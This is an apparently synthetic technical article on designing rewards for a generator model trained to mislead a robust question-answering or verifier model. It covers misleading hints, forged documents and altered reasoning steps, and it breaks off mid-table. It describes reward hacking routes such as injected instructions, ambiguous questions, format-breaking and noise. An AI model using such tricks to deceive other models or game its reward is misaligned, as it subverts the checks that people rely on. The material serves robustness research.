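# Designing the reward for a generator trained to mislead a robust answering model

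## The generator, the answerer and the training loop

Adversarial training of a question-answering model involves two language models. The generator learns to write material that makes the answerer give wrong answers, and the answerer learns to answer correctly despite it. The material can be a hint, a document, a critique, a worked solution or the question itself. When the question is whether a solution is correct, researchers call the answerer a verifier. Developers train models this way to expose and repair weaknesses that ordinary test questions miss. Most of the difficulty is in designing the generator's reward, the score the training program gives each piece of material, because that score depends on the answerer's errors. A robust answerer, one that already resists most misleading material, makes few.

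### A false hint and one turn of the loop

*Seirênes* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the solver must find the minimum of x² + 16y² for real numbers x and y satisfying 3x + 4y = 10. The answer key, which the program uses to mark every response, is 10. Without a hint, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reached this answer by substitution, with x = 3 and y = 1/4.

The researchers then added a hint from their own generator, which has only four billion parameters. The hint correctly starts from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality but uses the wrong coefficients. Since 3x + 4y is 3 times x plus 1 times 4y, the inequality should read 100 ≤ (3² + 1²)(x² + 16y²), which gives a minimum of 10. The hint has 3² + 4² in the first bracket, which gives a lower bound of 4. That bound is true, but no x and y that satisfy the constraint reach it. Gemini 3 Flash followed the hint to x = 30/13 and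 y = 10/13, where the expression equals 2500/169, or about 14.8, but wrote that this equals 4 and gave 4 as its answer. Most of the hints that Zhang and colleagues inspected similarly had a valid first step followed by an unjustified one.

Training repeats such encounters over thousands of questions. One cycle in their system runs like this:

1. The program draws a question and its key from a training set.
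2. The answerer attempts the question eight times with nothing added. These are the clean runs, and they show how hard the question is for the model as it stands.
3. The generator reads the question, though not the key, and writes two hints.
4. The answerer attempts the question eight more times with each hint in its prompt. These are the attacked runs.
5. A checking program compares every final answer with the key. The key still applies, because a hint adds text beside the problem and leaves the problem alone.
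6. The program adjusts the generator's weights (the numbers that fix a model's behaviour) so that damaging hints become more probable. It adjusts the answerer's weights so that correct attempts become more probable, on clean and attacked runs alike.

Each question therefore requires 24 attempted solutions and two hints. Zhang and colleagues use one set of weights for both roles and switch roles with the prompt, while other systems use two separate models.

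The simplest error reward for the generator, with its opposite for the answerer, is:

- generator's reward = 1 if the program marks the answer wrong, 0 if it marks it right
- answerer's reward = 1 − generator's reward

If the answerer fails six of eight attacked runs, the generator's average reward is 0.75 and the answerer's is 0.25. The generator would also average 0.75 on a question so hard that the answerer fails six of eight runs without an attack. Zhang and colleagues therefore reward the generator for the drop in accuracy, which is the clean success rate minus the attacked one.

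A game is zero-sum when one player's gain is always the other's loss. The two rewards above add up to 1 on every run, and subtracting one half from each makes the total zero without changing what either model should do. If the total varies, the game is non-zero-sum, and one outcome can be bad (or good) for both players. Giving the generator no reward for an unanswerable question makes the game non-zero-sum, because the answerer fails and neither model is rewarded.

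### How a reward changes a model

A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then drawing one. Neural networks normally learn by calculating how a tiny change in each weight would change the score, then adjusting the weights accordingly. Drawing a token breaks this calculation because a tiny change in a weight shifts the probabilities smoothly, but the drawn token either stays the same or jumps to a different one. The answerer's reply is also sampled, which adds a second break between the hint and the score. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Robust Adversarial Training Approach to Machine Reading Comprehension*, avoided the problem by optimising continuous blends of word vectors and then picking the closest real words.

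Most present-day systems use policy-gradient learning, a form of reinforcement learning that needs only the finished text and its score. In the form that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives, the update is:

change in weights ∝ A × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the sampled text, and π(y | x) is the probability the model gave that text. The gradient term is the direction to move the weights to make the text more probable. The factor A is the advantage, which is how much better the text scored than the average. A positive advantage makes the text more probable, a negative one makes it less probable, and a zero advantage changes nothing. Multiplying by the raw reward instead would make the updates noisy, particularly when rewards are all 0 or 1. Subtracting an average from the reward reduces the noise and, as Lambert shows, leaves the expected direction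 of the update unchanged.

The average has to come from somewhere. Group relative policy optimisation, a method from the DeepSeekMath paper of 2024, takes it from a group of samples for the same prompt. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, writes the advantage of sample i as:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the generator writes four hints for one question, the answerer tries once with each, and only the second hint fools it. The rewards are 0, 1, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The successful hint gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and the other three get −0.58 each. (Some programs compute the standard deviation with n − 1 in the denominator, which turns these into 1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention, along with group size and the diversity of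 rewards, among the things that affect how informative the estimate is.)

When all four hints fail, as they often do against a robust answerer, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from the question. If each hint has a 2% chance of working, all four fail in 0.98⁴, or 92%, of groups. A long run of such groups is one cause of collapse, a state in which a model no longer gets a useful training signal.

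Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies rare successes. A success has an advantage of 1.00 when half the group succeeds, 1.73 when one in four does and 3.87 when one in sixteen does. Lambert describes this as a bias towards questions with nearly uniform results. Some researchers drop the division for that reason, but this reduces learning from hard prompts where only a few samples succeed. For a generator facing a robust answerer, those few samples provide nearly all the signal, which is an argument for keeping the division. But the division magnifies marking mistakes equally. If the one "error" in sixteen is a correct answer that the checker misread, the generator gets its strongest push towards whatever produced the misreading.

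With only two hints in a group, normalising removes the size of the difference between their rewards. If the rewards differ at all, the advantages are always +1 and −1, whether the hints fooled the answerer eight and seven times or eight and zero times. Zhang and colleagues generate only two hints per question, and by default they use the raw accuracy drop as the multiplier, without normalising it.

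Many programs add a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. The program keeps a frozen copy of the model from before training as a reference and charges the trained model for drifting away from it:

penalty = β × average of [log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)]

The average is over texts that the trained model writes, and β scales the penalty. If a hint has 40 tokens and the trained generator gives each one a probability 10% higher than the reference model does, the bracket comes to 40 × ln 1.1 = 3.8. With β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.19, which reduces a reward of 1 to 0.81. Older methods subtract the penalty from the reward in this way, while group relative policy optimisation, as *Part I* notes, puts it in the loss as a separate term.

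The penalty discourages the generator from producing strange text that happens to make the answerer fail. It does little to discourage a fluent falsehood or a well-written question with no answer, since the reference model may assign both a fairly high probability. The penalty has also become less common. Lambert reports that many reasoning projects have stopped using it, and Zhang and colleagues set β to zero.

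### From distracting sentences to trained generators

The method builds on work in reading comprehension, where a model answers questions about a short passage. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added one distracting sentence to the end of each passage. In their best-known example, the passage says that John Elway played in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question is which quarterback was 38 in that game. The added sentence says that quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV. This doesn't contradict the passage, but a strong model of the time changed its answer from Elway to Dean.

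A program produced these sentences by fixed rules. It altered the names, numbers and adjectives in the question, invented a fake answer of the right type and joined the two into a statement. Crowd workers then corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the true answer. The attack used whichever remaining sentence lowered the model's score most. Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75% to 36%. Jia and Liang also tested people, because an attack that confuses people as well as models has probably made the question itself unclear. Adding one randomly chosen sentence to each passage lowered human readers' F1 score by 3.4 points and lowered that of one of the better models from 80.0 to 46.9.

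The obvious remedy was to train on such passages. Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, showed how that goes wrong. They trained one model on three datasets and moved the distracting sentence around at test time. In both of the adversarial datasets, altered passages made up 20% of the data. The F1 scores were:

| Training data | Distractor last | Distractor first | Distractor first, new fake answers |
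|---|---|---|---|
| Original passages only | 42.45 | 41.46 | 41.96 |
| With distractors from the 2017 recipe | 79.55 | 51.96 | 46.85 |
| With varied positions and fake answers | 76.95 | 77.45 | 77.06 |

The 79.55 overstates the model's robustness, because most of the gain disappears when the distractor sentence moves to the front. The recipe always put the distractor last and used a small set of fake answers, so the model could score well by ignoring the last sentence and avoiding those answers. Varying the distractor's position and the fake answers fixed this fault, but Liu and colleagues found that models trained on the varied data were still not robust to other kinds of attack. Their method repeatedly generated new misleading text against the current model and retrained the model on it, which raised one strong model's F1 by an average of 8.4 points across five adversarial test sets.

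By then, *Adversarial Networks for Machine Reading* (Grail, Perez and Silander, 2018) had already trained a reader against a second network that learned to obscure one word in each passage. The second network received a reward of 1 if the reader answered correctly on the original passage and wrongly on the obscured one, and 0 otherwise. After each round, the program retrained this network from scratch on all the rewards so far to predict which obscured words would make the reader fail, rather than updating it by policy gradient. It then used those predictions to choose 80% of the altered passages and chose the other 20% at random to keep exploring. The training loop is recognisably the modern one, including a weakness in the reward, which has no term for whether the passage still contains the answer after the word is obscured.

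Current designs replace the word-hiding network with a language model that can write any text. *Seirênes* is one example. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes another, in which an attacker trains alongside several different defender models and moves on to new strategies as the defenders learn to stop the old ones. Prover–verifier games, in which the generator writes whole solutions for a verifier to judge, belong to the same family.

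All this takes more computation than collecting a set of attacks once and reusing it. One reason to do it is that fixed attacks become less effective as the model trains. Zhang and colleagues trained the same four-billion-parameter model with hints written in advance and with hints from a generator that kept learning, and counted the training steps on which hints lowered the average success rate by more than 5 percentage points. When the model had written the hints itself before training, the share of such steps fell from 8.7% in the first half of training to 3.9% in the second. When Gemini 3 Flash, a much stronger model, had written them in advance, the share fell from 3.9% to 1.0%. With the learning generator, it rose from 18.4% to 20.4%. This is one model on mathematics problems, but the reading-comprehension results also suggest that a model learns to resist any fixed set of attacks.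 Training with the learning generator also raised the model's accuracy without hints on seven mathematics benchmarks from 47.8% to 58.0%, while two standard reinforcement-learning methods reached 52.1% and 53.7% on the same training budget.

The other reason is that rare errors are hard to find by hand. Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018), in *Trick Me If You Can*, built an interface that showed trivia writers a model's top five guesses and the words that influenced them, updating both as the writer typed. Using it, 115 writers produced 1,213 questions. In a test on sixty of these, human players did at least as well as on ordinary questions, while the accuracy of one model that nobody had targeted dropped from 54.1% to 32.4%. But that model already got nearly half of the ordinary questions wrong. Against an answerer that fails once in 200 attempts, a writer would need about 200 tries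 for each failure, and a generator can make that many in minutes. However, a generator, unlike the human writers, does not by itself ensure that its questions are valid. When Wallace and colleagues ran an automatic paraphrasing network on the same kind of trivia question, only 3% of its paraphrases were valid.

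## Making sure a counted error is a real error

The training program counts an error whenever the answerer's response doesn't match the answer key. Usually the answerer has made a mistake, but sometimes the key is wrong, the question has no single answer, or the marking program marks a correct response wrong. The generator gets the same reward in all these cases. These false errors matter little while the answerer makes many real mistakes, but they can supply most of the reward when the answerer is robust.

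### Why robustness makes this urgent

Suppose that 3% of items have a wrong key and the answerer errs on 1% of the valid ones. Suppose also that it answers the broken items truly, so the program marks it wrong on every one of them. The spurious share of all counted errors is then:

0.03 / (0.03 + 0.97 × 0.01) = 0.03 / 0.0397 ≈ 76%

If 3% of items have wrong keys, they make up only 13% of counted errors for an answerer that errs on 20% of valid items. For the better answerer, which errs on 1% of valid items, the designer would have to cut wrong keys to about one item in 900 to get their share below 10%. The 3% rate also applies only at the start of training. A broken item earns a reward of 1 every time and a valid one earns 0.01 on average, so the updates push the generator towards whatever produces broken items.

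The example is a little pessimistic because it assumes that every broken item produces a counted error. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) reviewed fifteen well-known test sets and found that about 5% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K were faulty. That was more than the error rate reported for the best models, so those models must have given the answer in the key on some faulty questions, perhaps by guessing what the writer meant. If the answerer in the example did this on half the broken items, the spurious share would be 61%. In most of the fifteen sets, faulty items still accounted for more than half of the models' failures.

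A more recent audit, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), found worse results. Physicists reviewed questions on which the original marker had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol. In three test sets drawn from public exercises and examinations, only 4 of 152 such cases were the model's own errors. The rest came from faulty questions, wrong answer keys or bad marking. An error reward would favour questions like these, because a strong model is always marked wrong on them. Expert-written questions have the same problem. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a review of the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam, passed 668 items unchanged and another 1,143 only after revision.

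### What the generator may write

The designer must first decide what the generator may write, because this affects how easily it can make the key false. A hint beside an unchanged question carries the least risk, because the key stays true as long as the answerer knows which text is the question. In the earlier problem of minimising x² + 16y² subject to 3x + 4y = 10, a hint saying "remember that x and y are integers" would change the right answer from 10 to 20 (at x = 2, y = 1) for anyone who took it as part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by telling the answerer that the hint "might help you solve the question, or not". They also tell the generator not to give a final answer or write anything blatantly false, though their reward doesn't enforce these rules.

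Hints can still exploit a badly written question. One problem, whose answer key was 1014, ended with a stray clause about a set of ten elements. The hint used that clause to argue that the answer was 2024 − 10 = 2014. Gemini 3 Flash had solved the problem without the hint, but with the hint it accepted 2014 as "a different interpretation of the question".

The clean run gives some protection against wrong answer keys. If the key is wrong and the answerer is right, the program marks the answer wrong both with and without the hint, so the accuracy drop is zero. A generator rewarded only for errors on attacked runs would get the full reward in that case.

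Adding a document is riskier. The answer key stays true if the question is about the world and the answerer can still find the real evidence, but if the question says "according to the passage", the answer depends on the passage. Replacing a fact in an existing document can also go wrong. In *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026), an audit found altered passages that still contained parts of the original answer, such as surnames, and the researchers replaced 39 questions. Some of their "wrong" multiple-choice options also meant the same thing. *MisleadQA* (2026) reports that both annotators passed 149 of 150 sampled items on every criterion. But the annotators assumed the source facts were correct, so their audit tested how the researchers had built the items and would not have found a wrong key.

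When the generator writes critiques, the answerer first writes a solution, the generator criticises it, and the answerer then decides whether to change its answer. The question and answer key stay fixed, but the critique may be right. If the first solution was wrong and the answerer changes to another wrong answer, the program would reward the generator for an error that already existed. Criticising only first solutions that match the key is safer, because any change of answer is then a change for the worse.

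The generator can also alter a step in the reasoning. In *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026) cut off a correct solution at the start or after a quarter, half or three quarters of its length. The generator rewrites roughly the next tenth, and the answerer must continue from there and reach the original answer. They use only questions that the answerer already solves reliably, so a failure mostly reflects the altered text. This works when the key is the final answer, but not when a verifier must judge the altered step itself. The key is then "incorrect", even if the generator only rephrased the step or replaced it with another valid one.

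A whole new question is the riskiest material because the old key no longer applies. The best protection is a program that computes the new one. *Tempo-Zero* (2026), which trains models on questions about videos, takes its keys from the record of a program's execution and uses no judge model or majority vote. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) has a generator write optimisation problems and multiplies its reward by a validity check:

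generator's reward = validity × correctness × structure

Validity is 1 if standard software can read the problem and solve it to a finite optimum, and 0 otherwise, so an invalid problem gets no reward regardless of its structure. The correctness factor is lower if the generator's own code fails to reproduce the software's answer. For programming tasks, *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) uses formal verification, which proves that a program meets its specification, and describes the resulting signal as sound and non-exploitable. This check is about as strong as possible, but it covers only the formal statement, so if the answerer reads an English version, the wording can still be wrong.

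Without such a check, the usual reward for question writers is highest for unsolvable questions, because it equals 1 minus the solve rate (*Search Self-play*, 2025). *CompassPlay* (2026) applies its version of the reward only when some attempts succeed and some fail.

### Spurious errors and how to spot them

Restricting the generator still leaves several ways to earn a reward without misleading anyone:

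| Route to the reward | Sign in the logs | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicting a condition of the question | Responses dispute a premise or use a condition missing from the original | Compare the conditions with the original; for a new question, have a solver look for any consistent answer |
| Making the question ambiguous | Answers gather around two values, each with sound reasoning | Have separate models restate the question before answering |
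| Breaking the answer format or the marker | More unreadable answers; "wrong" answers that equal the key | Count unreadable answers separately; use a second marker that tests for equivalence |
| Giving instructions instead of arguments | Commands and stock phrases that recur across unrelated questions | Attach the same text to other questions and see if it works equally well |
| Writing noise | Long or improbable text; failures unrelated to what it says | Shuffle the words and see if the damage remains |

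Checking that the answerer succeeds without the generator's text doesn't rule out errors caused by broken formats, injected instructions or noise. The answerer succeeds without them and fails with them, so the generator gets the full reward for the drop in accuracy. Resistance to injected instructions may be worth training in its own right, but a designer who wants the answerer to withstand bad arguments should keep the reward for injected instructions separate from the reward for misleading arguments.

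The marker is an easily overlooked source of false errors. In one case from the physics audit, GPT-5.6-Sol gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), while the key was √6P/18. The two are equal, but the marker gave no credit because it compared how the expressions were written. On such a test, a hint that led the answerer to leave roots in the denominator could lower the answerer's score without causing any mistakes.

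Testing the generator's material on other models also helps, since noise tuned to one model's quirks is less likely to affect another. The hints from Zhang and colleagues' small generator lowered GPT-5.1's average accuracy from 39.6% to 35.7% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 78.4% to 73.2%. But an ambiguous question would affect other models too, so this test only helps detect noise and similar artefacts.

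### Testing an altered step by its consequences

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SPC*, train a verifier to judge single steps in mathematical solutions. The generator takes a correct step, chooses one of five kinds of error (a miscalculation or a misread condition, for example) and rewrites the step. Having people check thousands of these would take too much labour, and the researchers expected a judge model to be biased. They test each step by what happens after it:

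1. A separate language model, the solver, attempts each problem four times. The researchers drop problems on which all four attempts fail.
2. They pick a step from a correct solution, and the generator alters it.
3. The same solver finishes the solution repeatedly from the original step and repeatedly from the altered one.
4. The altered step counts as a real error only if at least 75% of completions from the original step succeed and none from the altered step do.

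The generator receives +1 if its step passes this test and the verifier misses the error. It receives −1 if the verifier catches the error or the step fails the test. The penalty for invalid steps was important. Two rounds of training raised the share of the generator's steps that derailed the solver from 21.5% to 33.6%. When the researchers left failed attacks out of the training data, the share fell to 12.1% instead.

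The test can count a valid step as an error because it measures only whether the step does damage. A true but useless step, such as a valid substitution that leads to algebra the solver can't finish, can make every completion fail. The verifier would then lose reward for correctly accepting it. When there are few completions, they can also all fail by chance. If the solver still succeeds half the time after a valid rewrite, four completions will all fail in 6% of cases, and eight in 0.4%.

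The test also rejects real errors that the solver sometimes repairs. If the solver recovers from an error in 20% of completions, all eight completions fail only 17% of the time. In the other 83% of cases the generator loses a point for a real error, and this happens more often as the solver gets better at recovering. The solver should therefore be a fixed model, not the one learning to resist the generator. Chen and colleagues use ready-made solvers with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

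### Filtering by agreement

For whole questions, a common check is whether several separately trained answerers give the intended answer. Bartolo and colleagues (2021) used this check for reading comprehension in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*. Their program selects a phrase in a passage as the answer, and a generator writes a question to fit it, but sometimes the question doesn't fit. Given a passage about the actors who played the Master in *Doctor Who* and the answer Derek Jacobi, one generator wrote "Who replaced John Simm as the Tenth Doctor?", though Simm played the Master. The researchers read 30 questions from each version of the generator. Of the questions from versions trained only on questions that people wrote to fool models, 70% to 77% were valid. Adding ordinary questions to the training data raised this to 93%, which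 still leaves more than twice as many bad items as in the 76% example.

They then trained six answerers of the same design from different random starting points and compared several filters. The strict filter keeps a question only if all six answerers give the key. A more lenient one keeps it if at least five do. If fewer than five do, this filter replaces the key with the answer that at least two answerers agree on, or discards the question if none agree. The table gives F1 scores for a model trained on the remaining questions. People wrote the hard questions to fool a strong model of the time.

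| Filter | Questions left | F1, ordinary questions | F1, hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 566,730 | 82.6 | 32.8 |
| All six match the key | 250,188 | 86.2 | 40.3 |
| Keep, relabel or discard | 528,694 | 87.0 | 44.6 |

Both filters helped, but the strict one discarded 56% of the questions and helped less, particularly on the hard ones. Bartolo and colleagues note that it discards difficult questions that have a valid answer. This is almost inevitable, because a question that fools each of six independent answerers half the time will pass the filter only once in 64 tries, while one that fools them 1% of the time will pass 94% of the time. The filter therefore mostly keeps questions that would earn the generator little or no reward.

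Relabelling has a different fault, which is more dangerous in adversarial training. If four of the six answerers make the same mistake, their answer can become the new key, and the program will then penalise the correct answer. Answerers with the same design and training data are probably misled by many of the same questions. Vendrow and colleagues also say of their own method that agreement can't reveal a bad question if every model misreads it in the same way as the person who wrote the key.

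In the 76% example, a filter that removed nine in ten broken items and no valid ones would cut the spurious share to 24%. If it also removed half of the useful signal, the valid items that the answerer gets wrong, the share would be 38%.

It is better to have a person check the questions where models disagree with the answer key than to discard them automatically. Vendrow and colleagues inspected every question that at least one of their models missed. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistics exams, rechecked multiple-choice questions that at most one model had answered correctly and found two wrong keys. The other questions with near-zero scores were hard, needed an image or referred to another question. An automatic filter would have discarded the hard ones with the rest. The checking is manageable when the answerer is robust. In the example, it misses about 40 items in 1,000, and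 30 of those are broken. When people later tried to fool their models, Bartolo and colleagues had an expert check only the questions that the models missed. In a sample of 50 questions that the models had answered correctly, all were valid.

Rewarding the generator for passing the check is also risky. Hosking and Riedel (2019), in *Evaluating Rewards for Question Generation Models*, tried something similar, though they wanted good questions, not misleading ones. Their generator received a passage and an answer, and its reward was the F1 score of a model answering its question. This raised the score by 3.9 points, but the generator learned to point at the answer with questions such as "who in anglicans ?". The answer was John and Charles Wesley, and the passage had the word "anglicans" in brackets right after their names.

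Hosking and Riedel also combined this reward with one for probable-sounding language, and asked people to rate questions from 1 to 5. The answering model's score rose by 2.0 points, but the human ratings fell from 3.34 to 3.05 for fluency and from 3.12 to 2.75 for relevance. Across all the rated questions, the correlation between the answering model's score and human relevance ratings was only 0.439. The score was useful for spotting bad questions but of little use for confirming good ones. They suggest using such scores to filter or rank questions. That seems right for an adversarial generator, where the check can be used to withhold a reward but shouldn't add to it.

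### Marking refusals

An answer of "cannot determine" doesn't match an ordinary answer key, so a simple grading program counts it as an error. But it may be the only correct response if the question is broken. If the question is valid, the answerer has failed, but the generator hasn't misled it into giving a false answer.

In *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) insert forged documents into the search results of a question-answering agent. The attack earns the same credit whether the agent accepts the forgery as evidence or refuses to answer because it can't resolve the contradiction, and a judge model records which happened. Against DeepSeek-V3.2 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several documents, the first round of attacks produced 24% acceptances and 65% refusals. By the third round the figures were 6% and 81%. The agent's prompt described earlier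 attacks by then, which probably explains some of the fall in acceptances, but the attacker also had no incentive to deceive the agent rather than make it refuse.

An older attack called AuthChain produced 55% acceptances and 8% refusals on the same questions. Which attack is better depends on c, the credit for a refusal:

attack's score = share of acceptances + c × share of refusals

With c = 1, the first-round attack scores 0.89 and AuthChain scores 0.63. With c = 0, they score 0.24 and 0.55. AuthChain scores higher when c is below about 0.54. A designer who wants the generator to find convincing falsehoods should set c at or near zero.

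The accuracy drop implicitly sets c to 1. If the answerer gets all eight clean runs right, but under attack gets five right and one wrong and refuses twice, the drop is 0.375. Only 0.125 of that comes from a wrong answer, and the other 0.25 comes from refusals. Logging correct, wrong, refused and unreadable answers separately makes this split visible.

The answerer's reward needs its own rule for refusals. If refusals carry no penalty, the answerer can refuse whenever it sees suspicious material, and the generator soon has nothing to learn from. If refusals always count as errors, the answerer does better by guessing, even on a question with no answer, because a guess sometimes matches the key. A refusal should therefore earn nothing on an answerable question and full marks on one whose key is "cannot determine", and the training set should include both kinds. If several answerers refuse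 a question whose key gives an answer, that question should be checked for validity. When a forged document contradicts a real one and nothing available shows which is forged, the refusal is correct and the key is wrong.

Unanswerable questions also need to be written carefully. SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, deliberately includes them, but Vendrow and colleagues found that many were ambiguous or nonsensical. For example, a worker made an ordinary question unanswerable by changing "is" to "isn't", which produced "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?"

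## Rewards based on the answerer's mistakes

Once the program can distinguish most real errors from false ones, the designer has to decide how much to reward the generator for an error. The table lists five measures that researchers have used or proposed. Here p is the answerer's success rate on clean runs, p_h is its success rate with the generator's text h in the prompt, and q is the probability the answerer assigns to "yes" on a yes-or-no question.

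| Reward | Formula | Range | An easy way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 1 − p_h | 0 to 1 | Attack questions the answerer already fails |
| Accuracy drop | p − p_h | p − 1 to p | Break the answer format or inject instructions |
| Flip | 1 if a right first answer turns wrong, otherwise 0 | 0 or 1 | Provoke a second attempt and rely on chance mistakes |
| Perplexity | How improbable the correct answer has become | 1 to infinity | Write text that makes every sensible answer improbable |
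| Movement | Size of the change in q | 0 to 1 | Push the answer one way, then back again |

Only the last works without an answer key.

### Error rate and accuracy drop

Suppose the answerer attempts two questions eight times without a hint and eight times with one.

| Question | Right, clean | Right, with hint | Error rate | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
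| B | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.125 |

The hint for A caused errors on a question that the answerer had solved every time. The hint for B had little effect, because the answerer was already failing B, yet it earns more than the hint for A when the reward is the error rate. When the reward is the drop in accuracy, the hint for B earns a fifth as much as the hint for A.

The drop must also lie between p − 1 and p, so its limits depend on the question. On B, a hint can earn at most 0.25, and it would lose 0.75 if it accidentally led the answerer to the right answer every time. Zhang and colleagues, who use the accuracy drop in *Seirênes*, argue that these limits prevent common failures of adversarial training. The generator earns little on very hard questions or on easy ones where the answerer resists the hint. It earns large rewards only when a hint makes the answerer fail a question it can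 otherwise solve.

This benefit over the error rate matters less if the program, rather than the generator, picks the questions. For any one question, the error rate exceeds the drop by 1 − p, whatever the hint. If the program subtracts the average reward of a group of hints for the same question, that difference cancels and the two rewards produce identical advantages. Even without that subtraction, the two rewards give the same expected update, because the difference between them doesn't depend on the hint.

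The amount of noise does change. Take a question that the answerer solves 20% of the time and a hint that has no effect. Over eight clean and eight attacked runs, the average squared multiplier on the update is 0.66 under the error rate and 0.04 under the drop. Zhang and colleagues multiply by the raw drop, so in their system the clean success rate acts mainly as a baseline that makes the updates less noisy. (The equivalence isn't quite exact there, because they average each update over the tokens of the hint. A constant positive reward then makes short hints slightly more probable, and the error rate adds a larger constant.)

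The choice matters much more when the generator can choose or write its questions, because rewarding the error rate then favours questions like B. It also matters when the program compares hints for different questions, for example to train on the best tenth of them. With a robust answerer, the two rewards are nearly equal on most questions, differing by only 0.02 at p = 0.98. The clean runs are then useful mainly on the few questions that the answerer fails without any hint, including those with a wrong key.

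### Measuring a small drop

The program estimates both success rates from a handful of runs, so the measured drop contains a good deal of luck. With eight runs in each condition:

standard error = √[p(1 − p)/8 + p_h(1 − p_h)/8]

If both true rates are one half, this comes to 0.25. A hint with no effect would then show a drop of 0.25 or more in 23% of cases. Two hints for the same question share the clean runs, so random error in those runs shifts both rewards equally and doesn't change which hint scores higher. It does change the size of the update when the program uses the raw drop.

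A more robust answerer reduces the noise, but it reduces the signal more. If a hint lowers the true success rate from 98% to 93%, the drop is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. The designer would need about 136 runs in each condition to bring the standard error down to half the drop. Individual hints don't need to be measured that precisely, because the noise averages out over thousands of hints, but the generator will learn slowly.

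When the answerer gets every run right, the drop is zero. Zhang and colleagues discard such hints from the update, so nothing directly discourages the generator from writing more like them. They also remove a question once the answerer has solved it on every clean and hinted run in a single training step. By step 206, they had removed 3,531 of 6,853 questions this way. When they checked the removed questions, the model solved them 98.9% of the time, but that check used no hints. The rule can therefore remove a question on which hints still occasionally mislead the answerer. If each of two hints misleads it 2% of the time, the answerer has a 72% chance of getting all sixteen hinted runs right. Requiring the answerer to get every run right in several training steps would make it less likely that such questions are removed.

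### Results with the accuracy drop

*Seirênes* improved all three models that Zhang and colleagues trained. Besides the ten-point gain for the four-billion-parameter model, it raised the average across the same seven benchmarks from 13.8% to 22.9% for the weaker Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 56.7% to 63.9% for a 30-billion-parameter model. DAPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method used for comparison, raised these two models' averages to 17.4% and 60.1%. For the four-billion-parameter model, training with one hint per question gave a clear gain over training without hints, and the gain was larger with two hints and largest with four.

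These comparisons support the system as a whole, but they don't show that the accuracy-drop reward was responsible for the results, because Zhang and colleagues never replaced it with another reward while keeping everything else fixed. They leave alternative rewards to future work. If they switched to group averaging, replacing the accuracy drop with the error rate would make no difference. In their default version, any benefit of the accuracy drop over the error rate would have to come mostly from lower noise.

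### Paying for a right answer that turns wrong

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game*, reward their generator for changing the answerer's mind. In their Critic-Discernment Game, or CDG, the answerer first writes a solution to a mathematics problem. If the solution is wrong, a helpful critic points out the mistake. If it is right, a misleading critic, which is the generator here, makes up a mistake. The answerer doesn't know which critic it has and must decide whether to revise. The misleading critic's reward is:

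reward = [first answer right] × [revised answer wrong]

Each bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if false. Both critics receive the same prompt, which describes the solution as wrong and asks for the first mistake. Wang and colleagues did this to keep the critics' styles alike. Otherwise the answerer could learn to recognise the misleading critic by its style and ignore its arguments.

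A flip can also happen by chance. Suppose the answerer ignored the critique and its own first solution, and simply solved the problem again. It would be right the first time and wrong the second with probability:

p × (1 − p)

At p = 0.8 this is 0.16, and at p = 0.5 it reaches its maximum of 0.25. The misleading critic sees only right solutions, so a useless critique would earn it an average of 1 − p, or 0.2 in the first case. The accuracy drop would average p − p = 0. The two rewards differ because accuracy falls when right answers turn wrong and rises when wrong answers turn right:

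accuracy drop = share of right answers that turn wrong − share of wrong answers that turn right

The flip reward counts only the first share. With a fresh attempt, both shares equal p(1 − p), so they cancel in the drop, but the flip reward is still p(1 − p).

In CDG the answerer revises its first solution instead of starting afresh. The prompt contains the question, the first solution, the critique, a warning that the critique may be misleading, and a fixed phrase for rejecting it. An answerer that finds nothing wrong can keep its answer, so a useless critique should earn far less than 1 − p. It will still earn something, because models sometimes abandon right answers when merely asked to check them. When asked to check its work on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Wang and colleagues' model without CDG training changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.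 A designer could measure how often the answerer abandons right answers by asking for a revision without any critique, then subtract that rate from the reward.

Wang and colleagues deal with chance flips by setting a threshold. They train each critic on its own successful critiques, and to judge success they have the answerer revise its solution four times for each critique. A misleading critique enters the training data only if at least three of the four revisions turn a right answer into a wrong one. (The main text gives the rule as a success rate above 0.75, which would mean all four, but the appendix gives it as at least three.) If f is the chance that one revision flips, the chance of keeping the critique is 4f³(1 − f) + f⁴:

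| Chance that one revision flips | Chance that the program keeps the critique |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05% |
| 20% | 2.7% |
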